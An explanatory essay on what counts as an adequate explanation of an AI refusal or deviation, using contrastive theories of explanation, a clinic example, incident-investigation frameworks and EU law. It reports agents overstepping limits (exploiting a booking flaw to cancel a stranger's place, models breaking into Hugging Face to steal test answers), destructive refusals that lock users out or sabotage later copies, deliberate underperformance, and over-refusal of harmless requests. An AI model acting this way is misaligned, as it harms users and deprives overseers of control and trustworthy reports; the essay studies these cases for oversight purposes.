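# What Counts as an Adequate Explanation of an AI Refusal or Deviation

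## What is an overseer asking when a model refuses or deviates?

A language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. When other software lets a model send email, edit files or run commands, people call the combination an agent. Models and agents mostly do what people ask, but sometimes a model declines or an agent does something nobody told it to do. Whoever is responsible for it then wants to know why. There are several ways to answer, and they can give different explanations of the same event.

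A model *refuses* when it declines to do all or part of what someone asked. It *deviates* when it departs from its instructions or from the limits people have set for it. An *overseer* is a person who must decide what to do about a model's behaviour, such as the operator who runs the model in a business, the developer who trained it, an auditor, or an investigator after an incident.

### How a model comes to refuse

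A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore lead to "Sure" on one run and "I can't" on another, and the rest of the reply tends to follow from that opening.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested how consistently models refuse by putting 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each. The runs varied the random seed (the number that starts the random draw) and the temperature (which controls how often the draw strays from the most likely token). Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts got more than one of three verdicts (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). Some variation remained even at temperature zero, where the software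 always takes the most likely token. Larsen attributes this to tiny arithmetic differences in the chips and to errors by the model that labelled the replies. Instability also varied by topic, with a prompt counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies agreed. By that measure, 89% of the 112 requests involving copyrighted material were unstable, and none of the 15 requests about self-harm were.

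Those models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the percentages may not carry over, but the phenomenon does. *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l'IA »* (Guillaud, 2026) summarises an article by the journalist Arthur Holland Michel in which the health-policy researcher Ryan McBain repeatedly asks a leading model the same sensitive questions about suicide. The model usually refuses, but occasionally does not.

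Models learn to refuse through training. Guillaud explains that companies run their models through series of exercises, rewarding a refusal when the request is dangerous and penalising it when the request is harmless. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as a model that can "decline inappropriate or unsupported requests rather than comply indiscriminately". This training produces a tendency to refuse that is strongest for requests resembling those in the exercises. The model contains no list of forbidden requests that an overseer could look up, and it can also refuse a harmless request that resembles a dangerous one.

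### Four things that look alike from outside

When a person gets no result from a model, any of several different things may have happened. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,200 responses from 16 models using a scheme from pragmatics, the study of how people do things with words. They first classify each reply by whether it delivers the whole task, a recognisable part of it, or none of it. They judge this by what the reply contains, not what it announces, because models sometimes declare a refusal and then supply the material anyway, or do the reverse.

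When a reply provides nothing that was requested, the scheme records the reason given. In an *ethical* refusal, the model describes the requested act as harmful, improper or illegal. In a *policy* refusal, it cites its guidelines or its provider's rules without saying whether the act itself is wrong. In an *inability* refusal, it says it lacks a tool, access or some piece of knowledge, or mentions that it has no body or feelings. Some replies decline without giving a reason. Ethical and policy refusals are hard to separate because ethical views shape the policies. Li and colleagues distinguish them by whether the reply places responsibility on the act or on an outside rule, and they concede that many replies mix the two. Their labels describe only the wording of a reply, and a model can cite a policy when something else produced the refusal.

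The remaining possibility is that a filter, not the model, stopped the exchange. Many providers run a separate, smaller program that checks requests and replies and blocks those that look dangerous. In the study, such a filter blocked the request in 2% of cases. Li and colleagues describe this as "in some ways a maximally bare refusal" and exclude these cases, which is reasonable in a study of how models phrase things. An overseer still has to account for them, and may have trouble spotting them.

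Anthropic distinguishes a refusal by one of its Claude models from a block by a filter, but both reach the customer's software under the same label, "refusal" (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). A second field can name the filter that fired, such as the one for cybersecurity or the one for biology. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, that field and the accompanying explanation are both empty when a block fits no named category. Anthropic also warns in the guide that legitimate security and life-science work can trip the filters, and adds that another Claude model can usually answer the same request.

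The question "why did the model refuse?" can wrongly assume that the model refused. If a filter stopped the request, the model's values, instructions and reasoning may have had nothing to do with it, and studying them will produce an explanation for a refusal that never happened.

### Where refusal shades into deviation

Unlike a plain refusal, which only leaves the task undone, a deviation changes something. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports an everyday case in which an Australian man's AI assistant found a security flaw in a booking system and used it to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. When he then asked it to move him up a waitlist, the assistant discovered that the system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. The man's request concerned his own place in the queue, and the assistant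 cancelled someone else's without being asked.

That story contains no refusal, but refusal and deviation can occur together. The LessWrong post *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) uses the term "destructive refusals" for cases in which an AI system declines a task and also acts against the person who set it. In one example, an agent locked someone out of their company's AI system for more than 24 hours. In another, an agent writes memory files that later copies of it will read, to keep those copies from completing the task. In a third, an attacker plants suspicious text in material that a model reads, and the safeguards around the model respond by switching to a weaker one that is easier to attack.

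According to hadad, an agent should refuse with a block or a message and then stop, leaving the provider to decide whether to ban the account or call the authorities. The best supporting argument is about security. A third party can put whatever triggers a refusal in front of the agent, so if an agent locks out users who appear to be doing something terrible, an attacker can get an innocent user locked out just by planting an incriminating file. One possible objection is that an agent with good evidence of grave harm should do more than stop. hadad leaves room for "certain very extreme cases" but expects the burden to fall on legitimate users, because determined wrongdoers can run their agents in isolated environments where a lockout achieves little. hadad argues from a handful of cases and does not measure how often such refusals occur.

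For an overseer, a destructive refusal raises two questions that are easy to confuse: why the agent declined a task it could have done, and why it then locked the user out instead of just stopping. Suspicion of the user might explain why the agent declined but not why it locked the user out, since a suspicious agent can just decline.

A model can also refuse in part, without anyone seeing it, by deliberately doing poor work while implying that it is the best it can do. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, rules this out. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, it allows Claude to keep its reasons for declining to itself but requires it to be open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". A model that broke this rule would be deviating as well as refusing,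 and its overseer might never know to ask why.

### One refusal, three questions

In a hypothetical case, a clinic uses an assistant model that can read files and send email. The office manager tells it to email appointment reminders to the 40 patients listed in a spreadsheet, and it declines. It had sent the reminders without trouble the week before. This week's spreadsheet has a new column with each patient's diagnosis.

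The manager asks why the model refused. Philosophers who hold a contrastive view of explanation would ask which alternative she has in mind, and there are at least three.

She may be asking why the model refused *rather than sending the reminders*, because she needs them to go out. A plausible answer is that the sheet contained medical information and training had made the model less likely to email anything from such a file.

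She may want to know why the model refused *instead of asking first*. The diagnosis column doesn't explain this well, because a sensitive column is as good a reason to write back "Shall I leave out the diagnoses?" as it is to decline. The explanation must lie elsewhere, perhaps in an instruction not to interrupt staff with questions, or in training that rewarded clean refusals and seldom rewarded queries.

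Or she may be asking why the model refused *rather than doing as it did last week*. The model's general wariness about medical data doesn't explain that difference, because the model was presumably just as wary last week. The new column is the obvious candidate, but the provider may have updated the model in the meantime, or random variation in token sampling may have produced a different reply. Larsen's figures come from harmful prompts, so they offer little direct evidence about a clinic's reminders. Still, replies in that study were least consistent when it was debatable whether the request was harmful, and a routine task that includes diagnoses could well be such a request.

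All of this assumes that the model itself declined. The clinic's model might have called the mailing a breach of patients' privacy, cited a rule about health records, or reported that it had lost access to the mail account. But a biology filter might have stopped the request because of a medical term in the new column. In that case, the question about asking first needs a different answer, because such a filter can only let a request through or stop it.

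### Kinds of explanation, and what none of them settles

Explanations of a model's behaviour come in three broad families. An *attribution* is a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. In the clinic's case, the heading "Diagnosis" might get a high score and the patients' names a low one.

A *mechanistic explanation* explains the behaviour in terms of the model's internal components and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For instance, Joad and colleagues average a model's activations over prompts that call for a refusal, subtract the average over harmless prompts, and treat the difference as a direction. When they push the activations along that direction, the model refuses more requests, including harmless ones.

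A *natural-language explanation* gives the reason in ordinary words. It is usually the model's own stated reason, given in its reply or when somebody asks later. The manager could also do without all three, delete the column and run the request again.

Any of these, if it works, identifies what produced the behaviour. Whether the behaviour was justified is a separate question. Suppose the diagnosis column did cause the refusal. The refusal may still have been a mistake, because a reminder needs only a time and a place, and the reminders could have gone out without the diagnoses. Or suppose the model declined only because it had lost access to the mail account. The manager might then notice the diagnoses and be glad that nothing went out, but that good reason for stopping the mailing would not have caused the refusal.

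Lists of refusal types in the research literature sometimes mix causes of refusal with verdicts on it. Joad and colleagues group their test prompts under safety and policy, missing capabilities, missing information, and over-refusal. A prompt in any of the first three groups gives the model some ground for declining. "Over-refusal" means the model had no legitimate ground, which is a verdict on the refusal and doesn't explain what caused it.

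## What makes an answer to "why this rather than that?" correct?

The clinic manager's three questions concern one refusal and differ only in the alternative she sets against it. Philosophers began to work out why the alternative matters around 1980, and one of their standard examples is the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." *Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) credits the philosopher Alan Garfinkel with observing that this answer explains why Sutton robbed banks rather than other things, but not why he robbed rather than not robbing. Garfinkel concluded that people explain a state of affairs "together with a definite space of alternatives to it".

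Sutton's reply is true and explains something, but it doesn't answer the journalist's question. An engineer makes the same mistake by pointing to the diagnoses when the manager wants to know why the model didn't ask first.

### The parts of a why-question

Bas van Fraassen turned this idea into a formal theory in his book *The Scientific Image*. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, a chapter of that book, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question and gives every such question three parts:

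- The *topic*, P, is the proposition that the questioner wants explained.
- The *contrast class*, X, is the set of alternatives she has in mind, including the topic itself.
- The *relevance relation*, R, determines what sort of thing she will count as an answer.

In the Sutton story, the contrast class determines what counts as an answer. Van Fraassen's own example is Adam, who ate the apple rather than a pear because Eve offered him an apple. Why he ate it rather than refusing it is a question about his motives.

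The relevance relation is easier to overlook. If someone asks why blood circulates, "because the heart pumps it" and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" are both good answers, but they suit people who want different kinds of explanation. Similarly, one overseer may want to know what in the prompt triggered a refusal, while another may want to know what in the training made the model liable to refuse.

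A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where P is the topic and X is the contrast class. It is true when P is true, the other members of X are false, A is true, and A bears the relevance relation R to P and X. The question presupposes that the topic is true, that none of the alternatives happened, and that there is some relevant truth to report. When a presupposition is false, the right response is to correct it. For instance, if a filter blocked the clinic's mailing, "Why did the model refuse rather than ask?" falsely presupposes that the model refused.

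So far this only separates answers from non-answers. Van Fraassen judges how good an answer is by how probable A is, how far A favours the topic over its alternatives, and how A compares with other possible answers.

An answer favours the topic over an alternative if it raises the odds of the topic against that alternative, even if it makes the topic itself less likely. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model given a sheet of diagnoses would refuse 45% of the time, ask 45% of the time and send the emails 10% of the time. After someone adds an instruction not to interrupt staff with questions, the model refuses 40% of the time, asks 5% of the time and sends 55% of the time. Refusals are slightly rarer, but the odds of refusing against asking have risen from 1:1 to 8:1. The instruction is therefore a good answer to "why did it refuse rather than ask?" but a bad answer to "why did it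 refuse rather than send?", because it made sending more likely.

This is hard to apply because the manager already knows that the model refused, so for her the probability of a refusal is 1 whatever A is. Van Fraassen's solution is for her to set that knowledge aside and judge A using general theory and some of the other facts she knows. He admits that he can't say much about how to choose those facts, and adds that his rivals can't either.

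He compares answers using a case about university admissions. A university admitted a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male ones, so being a woman seemed to help explain why Janet didn't get in. But each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women tended to apply to the departments with lower admission rates. Once we know that Janet applied to the history department, her sex adds nothing to the explanation. Statisticians say that the department *screens off* her sex. At the clinic, refusals might be more common with files from the billing office only because those files tend to contain diagnoses. The column would then screen off the office, and an overseer who blamed the office would be mistaken.

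### Can anything count as an answer?

Van Fraassen puts almost no limit on the relevance relation. He lets a questioner treat witches' spells as relevant and rules them out only later, when evaluating the answer. In his theory, "because" signals only that the reason given is relevant in this context, not that it caused anything.

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, object that this allows far too many explanations. If any relation will do, then for almost any two truths there is a context in which one explains the other. Someone could pick a relation that links refusals to days of the week, and "because it was Tuesday" would become an answer. Van Fraassen could restrict the relation to exclude such answers, but then he would have to grant that theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting what people observe, and his empiricism is meant to do without such a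 merit.

Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, replies that this criticism misunderstands the role of context. The reply has some merit. The context includes the theories that the people in it accept, and the clinic's staff accept no theory on which Tuesdays affect whether a model refuses, so "Because it was Tuesday" would rate as a very poor answer. But the context also supplies the standards for rating answers. People with sufficiently bad theories could give the Tuesday answer the highest rating, and van Fraassen could fault their explanation only by saying that their theories about the world are false.

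As a criticism of van Fraassen's theory as a complete account of explanation, I think the objection succeeds.

It is a minor problem for an overseer, though, because she can accept the restriction that van Fraassen resists. She wants to know what to change to get the reminders sent, so only causes are relevant to her. Whether the day of the week affects refusals then doesn't depend on what anyone in the clinic believes.

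### Which causes explain a contrast

Restricting answers to causes still leaves too many candidates. Lewis's *Causal Explanation* describes a car crash involving an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. The crash depended on each of these, and each had causes of its own, going back to the driver's upbringing and beyond. Lewis holds that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. People who name different parts of that history as "the cause" needn't disagree about what happened.

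The contrast in a why-question determines which part of the causal history an explanation should supply. On Lewis's account, the questioner wants information about the actual history that would not also have applied to the alternative's history, had the alternative happened. Lewis says he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains also helped to cause the trip, but it would equally have helped to cause a trip to Oxford, so it doesn't explain the choice. By the same test, the clinic model's wariness about medical data doesn't explain why it refused rather than asked.

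Peter Lipton gave a counterexample to this account. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation would still be a cause of his going to Melbourne, and it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so it passes Lewis's test. But it no longer explains why he went to one rather than the other. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton therefore looks for a difference between what actually happened on each side of the contrast.

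Lipton's Difference Condition (1990) requires an explanation of why P rather than Q to cite "a causal difference between P and not-Q". This means that something helped cause P and no corresponding event occurred in the case of not-Q. For example, if someone went to Monash rather than Oxford, an invitation from Monash meets the condition if Oxford did not invite them.

His main example is paresis, a brain disease that develops in some people with untreated syphilis. Smith has paresis and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis. If both had syphilis, Smith's syphilis does not explain the contrast, although it is still a cause of his paresis.

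Most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so Smith's infection was far from enough to produce it. Kitcher traces the example to the philosopher Michael Scriven, who used it to argue that people can explain events that were very unlikely. This fits Lipton's account, on which the explainer has to show only what set Smith apart from Jones, not that Smith was bound to fall ill.

This matters for language models because their replies involve a random draw. A diagnosis column could explain why a model refused this week rather than last week, even if the model sends most files that have one. The analogy with paresis is limited, however, because paresis develops only after syphilis, whereas refusals have many causes. Suppose a model refuses to send 5% of files without a diagnosis column and 20% of files with one, and that the column never prevents a refusal. Then about a quarter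 of the refusals of files with the column would have happened without it. The column is probably a cause of any given refusal of such a file, but the overseer can't be sure.

Lipton also explains why a real comparison case is useful. When we ask why something happened, we often want to know what would have been different earlier if it hadn't. That question is too vague, because there are many ways for a thing not to happen. Choosing a comparison case holds fixed whatever the two cases share. If we ask why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, we hold fixed its usual lack of food reserves, and the answer is the drought. If we instead compare India with other countries that also suffered drought, the answer is its lack of reserves, because the drought is now what the cases share.

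The questioner doesn't need to know what the shared features are. When the manager compares this week's refusal with last week's successful mailing, she holds fixed everything in the system that stayed the same, including parts she has never heard of. Lipton makes a similar point about a car that belches black smoke. The causes of the smoke include many things that the engine also needs to run normally, and removing one of those might only stop the car. Asking why it smokes *rather than running normally* directs the mechanic to the fault.

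Lipton himself lists several unresolved problems with the Difference Condition. He has no general account of which event "corresponds" to a cause. For example, Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that is clearly the wrong absence to cite in explaining why he didn't go to Oxford. The condition also doesn't fit neatly when there is only one actual case, as when someone asks why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell. In the clinic, "why did it refuse rather than ask?" is such a question, because nobody has a run in which the model asked.

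Explanations that cite an absence raise another problem. Nobody told the clinic's model that it could leave out a column, but nobody told it countless other things either. *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem* argues that a small amendment to Lipton's condition can pick out the few absences that belong in an explanation. The contrast does seem to help, because a missing permission to leave out columns matters if a model with that permission would have sent the reminders.

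Jonathan Schaffer goes further and holds that causation itself is contrastive. On his view, a full causal claim includes an alternative to the cause as well as to the effect: this rather than that caused one outcome rather than another. Hitchcock, in *The role of contrast in causal and explanatory claims*, likewise gives a single account of contrast in causal claims and explanations, based on the theory that causes change probabilities. The alternative to the cause is useful in practice, because a manager told only that the diagnosis column caused the refusal doesn't know what to put in its place. Removing the column might have led the AI to send instead of refuse, while replacing it with one headed "Medication" might have made no difference.

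### Two kinds of question in a causal model

These accounts rely on the reader's sense of what would have happened if something had been different, whereas Miller uses an explicit model. He came to the problem from explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable to people. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), his earlier survey of more than 250 publications, found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and that most AI researchers seemed unaware of this.

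A *structural causal model* consists of variables and functions. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and each of the others has a function that computes its value from other variables. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, one replaces its function with a chosen value, leaves the other functions alone and recomputes the outcome.

A toy model of the clinic needs three variables. *D* records whether the sheet has a diagnosis column, *N* whether the model has an instruction not to interrupt staff, and *O* what the model does. Let the function for *O* work as follows:

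| Diagnosis column (*D*) | Instruction not to interrupt (*N*) | Outcome (*O*) |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes or no | send |
| yes | no | ask |
| yes | yes | refuse |

This week both *D* and *N* are "yes", and the model refuses.

Miller distinguishes two kinds of contrastive question. A *counterfactual* question asks why the fact occurred rather than a foil that could have occurred in the same situation. A *bi-factual* question asks why one thing happened in this situation when something else actually happened in another.

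The answer to either kind of question is a pair of values for the same variable or variables. For a counterfactual question, the value on the fact's side must be part of a cause of the fact, and the value on the foil's side must be part of a cause of the foil in some hypothetical setting that the model allows. The two sides must have no value in common, which is a formal version of Lipton's Difference Condition. The pair must also include as many variables as these conditions permit.

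In the toy model, the answer to "why did it refuse rather than send?" is the pair ⟨*D* = yes, *D* = no⟩, and the answer to "why did it refuse rather than ask?" is ⟨*N* = yes, *N* = no⟩. The diagnosis column helps cause the refusal, but it would also have helped cause a question, so it is not part of the second answer.

A bi-factual question compares two events that both happened, so the second value in the answer must be part of a cause of what happened in the other situation. If last week's sheet had no diagnosis column and the model had the same instruction, the answer to "why did it refuse this week but send last week?" is again ⟨*D* = yes, *D* = no⟩. If the provider updated the model between the two requests, the functions may differ as well as the inputs, and the answer can cite a changed function under Miller's general definition.

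Miller knew of no earlier work in explainable AI on bi-factual questions, although people ask them. In one study he cites, some intensive-care clinicians who used an AI diagnosis system wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

One of Miller's examples shows how an answer can fall short. A simple program identifies insects and spiders by their features. It labels an image "bee" rather than "fly" because the animal has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. Both have six legs, so the legs are not part of the answer. If someone changes only the number of wings to two, the program outputs "unknown" instead of "fly", because nothing in its table has both a stinger and two wings. Preventing the fact ("bee") is easier than producing the foil ("fly"). Similarly, if the manager removed an instruction and the model then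 sent the diagnoses to everyone, she would have ended the refusal without learning why the model hadn't asked.

Miller proves that his definition meets a standard set by Germund Hesslow, who used the example of a barn that burned down after someone dropped a cigarette in the hay. The cigarette explains why this barn burned and others didn't because it meets Hesslow's two requirements: this barn would not have burned without it, and the other barns would have burned with a cigarette in their hay. Oxygen fails the second requirement, because the other barns had oxygen and didn't burn.

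Smith's syphilis also fails Miller's version. Without syphilis he would have escaped paresis, but giving Jones syphilis would probably not have given him paresis. So Miller's version demands more than Lipton's, and an explanation that meets it must also include whatever else separated Smith from Jones. With a language model, that could include the random draw, which a structural model can treat as one more outside variable. An overseer's purpose determines how much of this she needs. A *difference-maker* is a factor whose change would have brought about the foil instead of the fact, and finding one is enough for someone who wants this week's reminders sent. Someone who wants to know whether other clinics will meet the same refusal also needs to know what effect the column has when it appears in their files.

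The larger difficulty is that Miller assumes the explainer knows the whole causal model and only has to choose what to tell. Nobody has a readable function for what a large language model does with a spreadsheet. His definitions specify what a correct answer would be, but not how to find it.

An explanation can also name a correct cause without being useful. Miller requires an explanation to tell the questioner something she didn't already know, so a manager who has seen the new column learns little from hearing that it is there. Lewis notes that an explainer may be right by luck, with no good reason to believe what he said, in which case the information is correct but the act of explaining is still unsatisfactory.

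### Do contrastive questions reduce to ordinary ones?

Some philosophers doubt that contrastive questions are a special kind of question. In 1988 Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" means "why P and not Q?" David-Hillel Ruben similarly treated a contrastive explanation as a conjunction that joins the histories of the two events. If they are right, an overseer could explain why the model refused, explain why it didn't ask, and combine the two explanations.

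Lipton replies with the example of a race that Johnson won after taking steroids. Christie took none, so the steroids explain why Johnson won rather than Christie. Williams also took them, so they don't explain why Johnson won rather than Williams. If it were enough to explain Johnson's victory and add that only one runner can win, the steroids would explain both contrasts equally well.

Miller adds that a person can answer a contrastive question while knowing too little to answer the ordinary one. Someone who knows only that the animal in the image has four wings can't fully explain why the program called it a bee, but she can give a satisfactory reason why it said "bee" rather than "fly". A defender of reduction could reply that she has given part of the explanation of "bee and not fly", and that the conversation made clear which part the questioner wanted. Lewis takes a similar position,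 treating a contrast as a way to indicate what sort of information the questioner wants about a single causal history.

Miller's own mathematics partly supports the reductionists. He proves that the contrastive causes of P rather than Q match the ordinary causes of P in a model where exactly one of P and Q must happen. A contrastive question therefore reduces to an ordinary one, but only after someone has used the foil, Q, to restrict what the model allows to happen.

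Philosophers have not settled whether the things we explain are contrastive, and Gijsbers (2018) was still examining the question. This makes little difference to an overseer. On either view, she has to specify the alternative, and an answer that would fit the alternative equally well doesn't help her.

### When removing one cause changes nothing

A more practical objection comes from *overdetermination*, where an outcome has two or more causes, each enough to produce it. Suppose the clinic also has a rule against mass emails, and either the rule or the diagnosis column alone would make the model refuse. If the manager deletes the column, the model still refuses. If she restores the column and removes the rule, it refuses again. Neither factor is a difference-maker by itself, although the refusal certainly had causes.

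An extended version of Miller's insect program compares its own identification of an image with a label that a person has attached. The check fails only if both name an animal and the names disagree. An unlabelled image of a seven-legged spider passes because the program can't identify a spider with seven legs. The missing label would also be enough for it to pass, so adding only the eighth leg or only a label doesn't make the check fail. Under the definition of cause that Miller borrows from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, the *pair*, seven legs and no label, is a cause. To get the foil, a failed check, one has to change both, for example to an eight-legged spider with the label "beetle".

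The same treatment gives the manager a correct answer, which is that the model refused rather than sending the reminders because of the column and the rule. But that wording also fits a quite different case, in which the model refuses only when both are present:

| Diagnosis column | Rule against mass email | If either is enough | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | refuse | refuse |
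| no | yes | refuse | send |
| yes | no | refuse | send |
| no | no | send | send |

The top and bottom rows are identical in the two cases, so if last week's run had neither the column nor the rule, the manager can't tell which case she is in by comparing it with this week's. If the problem occurs only when both are present, she can fix it by removing whichever is easier, but if either alone is enough to cause it, she must remove both. Lipton saw that several differences might work in the same direction or against each other, and left open what an explanation should then contain.

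So the objection shows that some contrasts have no single difference-maker, which is compatible with the contrastive theory as long as answers may name a set of factors and describe how they combine. A narrower question sometimes still has a simple answer. If the model's reply cited the rule on mass email, the manager can ask why it cited that rule rather than the patients' privacy. One line in the model's instructions might explain that choice, even if no single change would have got the reminders sent.

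## What does an overseer need an explanation to do?

An overseer usually asks for an explanation because she has a decision to make. At the clinic, the office manager can let the refusal stand, override it or change the model's instructions. The developer can retrain the model or restrict what it may do. If an agent has caused harm, someone must also decide whether to file an incident report and what to put in it. These decisions depend on different contrasts, so an explanation that settles one may not help with another.

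### Matching the contrast to the decision

The manager needs to know why the model refused to send the reminders before she can judge whether the refusal was right and whether to let it stand. If the model refused because the sheet included diagnoses, she will probably be glad it did and upload a sheet without them. If it mistook the reminders for spam, she can tell it to go ahead or send them herself.

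When the overseer turns to the instructions, it is more useful to ask why the model didn't ask a question instead. If the reason was the instruction not to interrupt staff, she can delete it. But deleting it would affect every later request too, so she also needs some idea of how often the model would then interrupt people over minor matters.

A developer considering retraining the model needs a comparison that holds the clinic's prompt fixed. Comparing this week's refusal with last week's mailing points to the spreadsheet. Comparing the refusal with the response of another model that sent the reminders, given the same spreadsheet and instructions, points to a difference between the models, which may come from their training. Lipton's famine example works the same way. The developer needs to know less to justify a restriction, such as removing the model's access to email, than to justify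 retraining. It is enough to know that the behaviour can't happen without that access.

An overseer's decision about a deviation often depends on whether the agent misunderstood what people wanted, or understood and went ahead anyway. The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* compares the remedies for a destructive action in each case. If the model was confused, a simple filter that holds such actions until a user approves them should be enough. If it was deliberately subverting its instructions, it would get around the filter, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive protection.

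Both stories explain why the agent acted destructively rather than leaving things alone. But if the agent had been clearly told that the action was forbidden, a confused agent would probably have stopped, while a subversive one would have looked for another route. *Why did my model do that?*, which describes investigations of several suspicious actions by models, adds that the methods must be able to exonerate a model as well as incriminate it.

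Incident reports can presuppose an answer to this question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, has catalogued 44 cases so far in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each case for deception and for overreach, defined as how far beyond its intended scope the agent "knowingly" went. METR counts 25 cases with elements of both. But scoring what an agent did knowingly requires first judging what it knew, and the choice of remedy depends on that same judgement.

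An overseer who reports an incident should record what the agent did separately from why she thinks it did so, because few policymakers can examine the model themselves. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president stressed that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed from AI systems.

### What METR wants investigators to find out

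In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. On 28 July, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, a framework for investigating such events. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, by a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, uses "propensity" to mean what a model will try to do. Most tests of AI systems instead measure what a model can do.

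According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants an investigation to establish the scope and character of the misbehaviour and then its root cause. Under scope and character, investigators would find out:

- which models took part, under what conditions, and with what safeguards in place
- how the agent's reasoning developed during the incident
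- whether it took active steps to deceive people, and whether separate copies of a model colluded
- whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances

METR wants to know the root cause, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs (training that rewards some outputs over others) strengthened the behaviour and whether the behaviour appeared suddenly. Investigators should also judge whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the cause.

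METR asks for the access needed to answer these questions. Investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need interviews with staff, and complete transcripts or the environments in which the models worked. They would use AI classifiers to search the training data and estimate how often similar incidents occurred during training. For a deeper investigation, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

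Rerunning a model in an altered situation shows what it would have done in different circumstances. An ablation trains a model again without some of the data. This takes far more compute, but it shows what the model would have done with different training, so it bears directly on a decision to retrain.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner. Many decisions can't wait for the root cause, but a narrow investigation may never find it. When METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face incident, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* complained that the investigation's terms ruled out asking how and why the activity arose.

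### A €10 phone contract

European law gives some people a right to an explanation of an automated decision, and a recent case shows how much the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the courts call CK, a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision based solely on automated processing seriously affects them. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to give CK that information. The company went to court and lost its argument that trade secrecy protected it from having to say more.

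The company had given CK misleading as well as incomplete information. It said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it supplied a score and other details that made her credit look very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

A court in Vienna then had to decide what the company must give CK. The court's expert wanted her to receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would get the same value. Under this proposal, the company would also hand over a list of the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

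The Court of Justice of the European Union, which rules on the meaning of EU law, gave a less technical answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough to satisfy that right.

The Court said that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. It did not require companies to give this information or rule out other kinds of explanation. The Court was equally cautious in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), writing that this information "could in particular be appropriate".

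The judgment comes closer to requiring a contrastive explanation when it addresses the two conflicting results. If the Vienna court finds that the real assessment differed from the one the company sent CK, the information she can claim includes an explanation of the difference. Why the two differ is a bi-factual question in Miller's terms, because the company produced both results.

According to the Court, the main purpose of the right is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. An explanation may therefore need to cite causes that the person can't change. If CK's age had made the difference, she couldn't have changed it, but she could have argued that it shouldn't count. Similarly, a manager deciding whether to override a refusal may need to know about a cause she can't change, because she has to judge whether it was a good reason to refuse.

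### What the AI Act adds

CK was the person the decision affected, and the GDPR protects people in her position. The EU's AI Act also provides for overseers, but only those of systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires providers to supply such a system in a form that lets overseers understand what it can and can't do and notice when it malfunctions. Overseers must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much, which a fluent explanation could make worse.

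So overseers are expected under the Act to make some of the decisions described above, but Article 14 gives them no right to be told why a system produced a particular output. It requires only that they be able to interpret outputs, taking into account, for example, the tools available.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, sets two starting dates:

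| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

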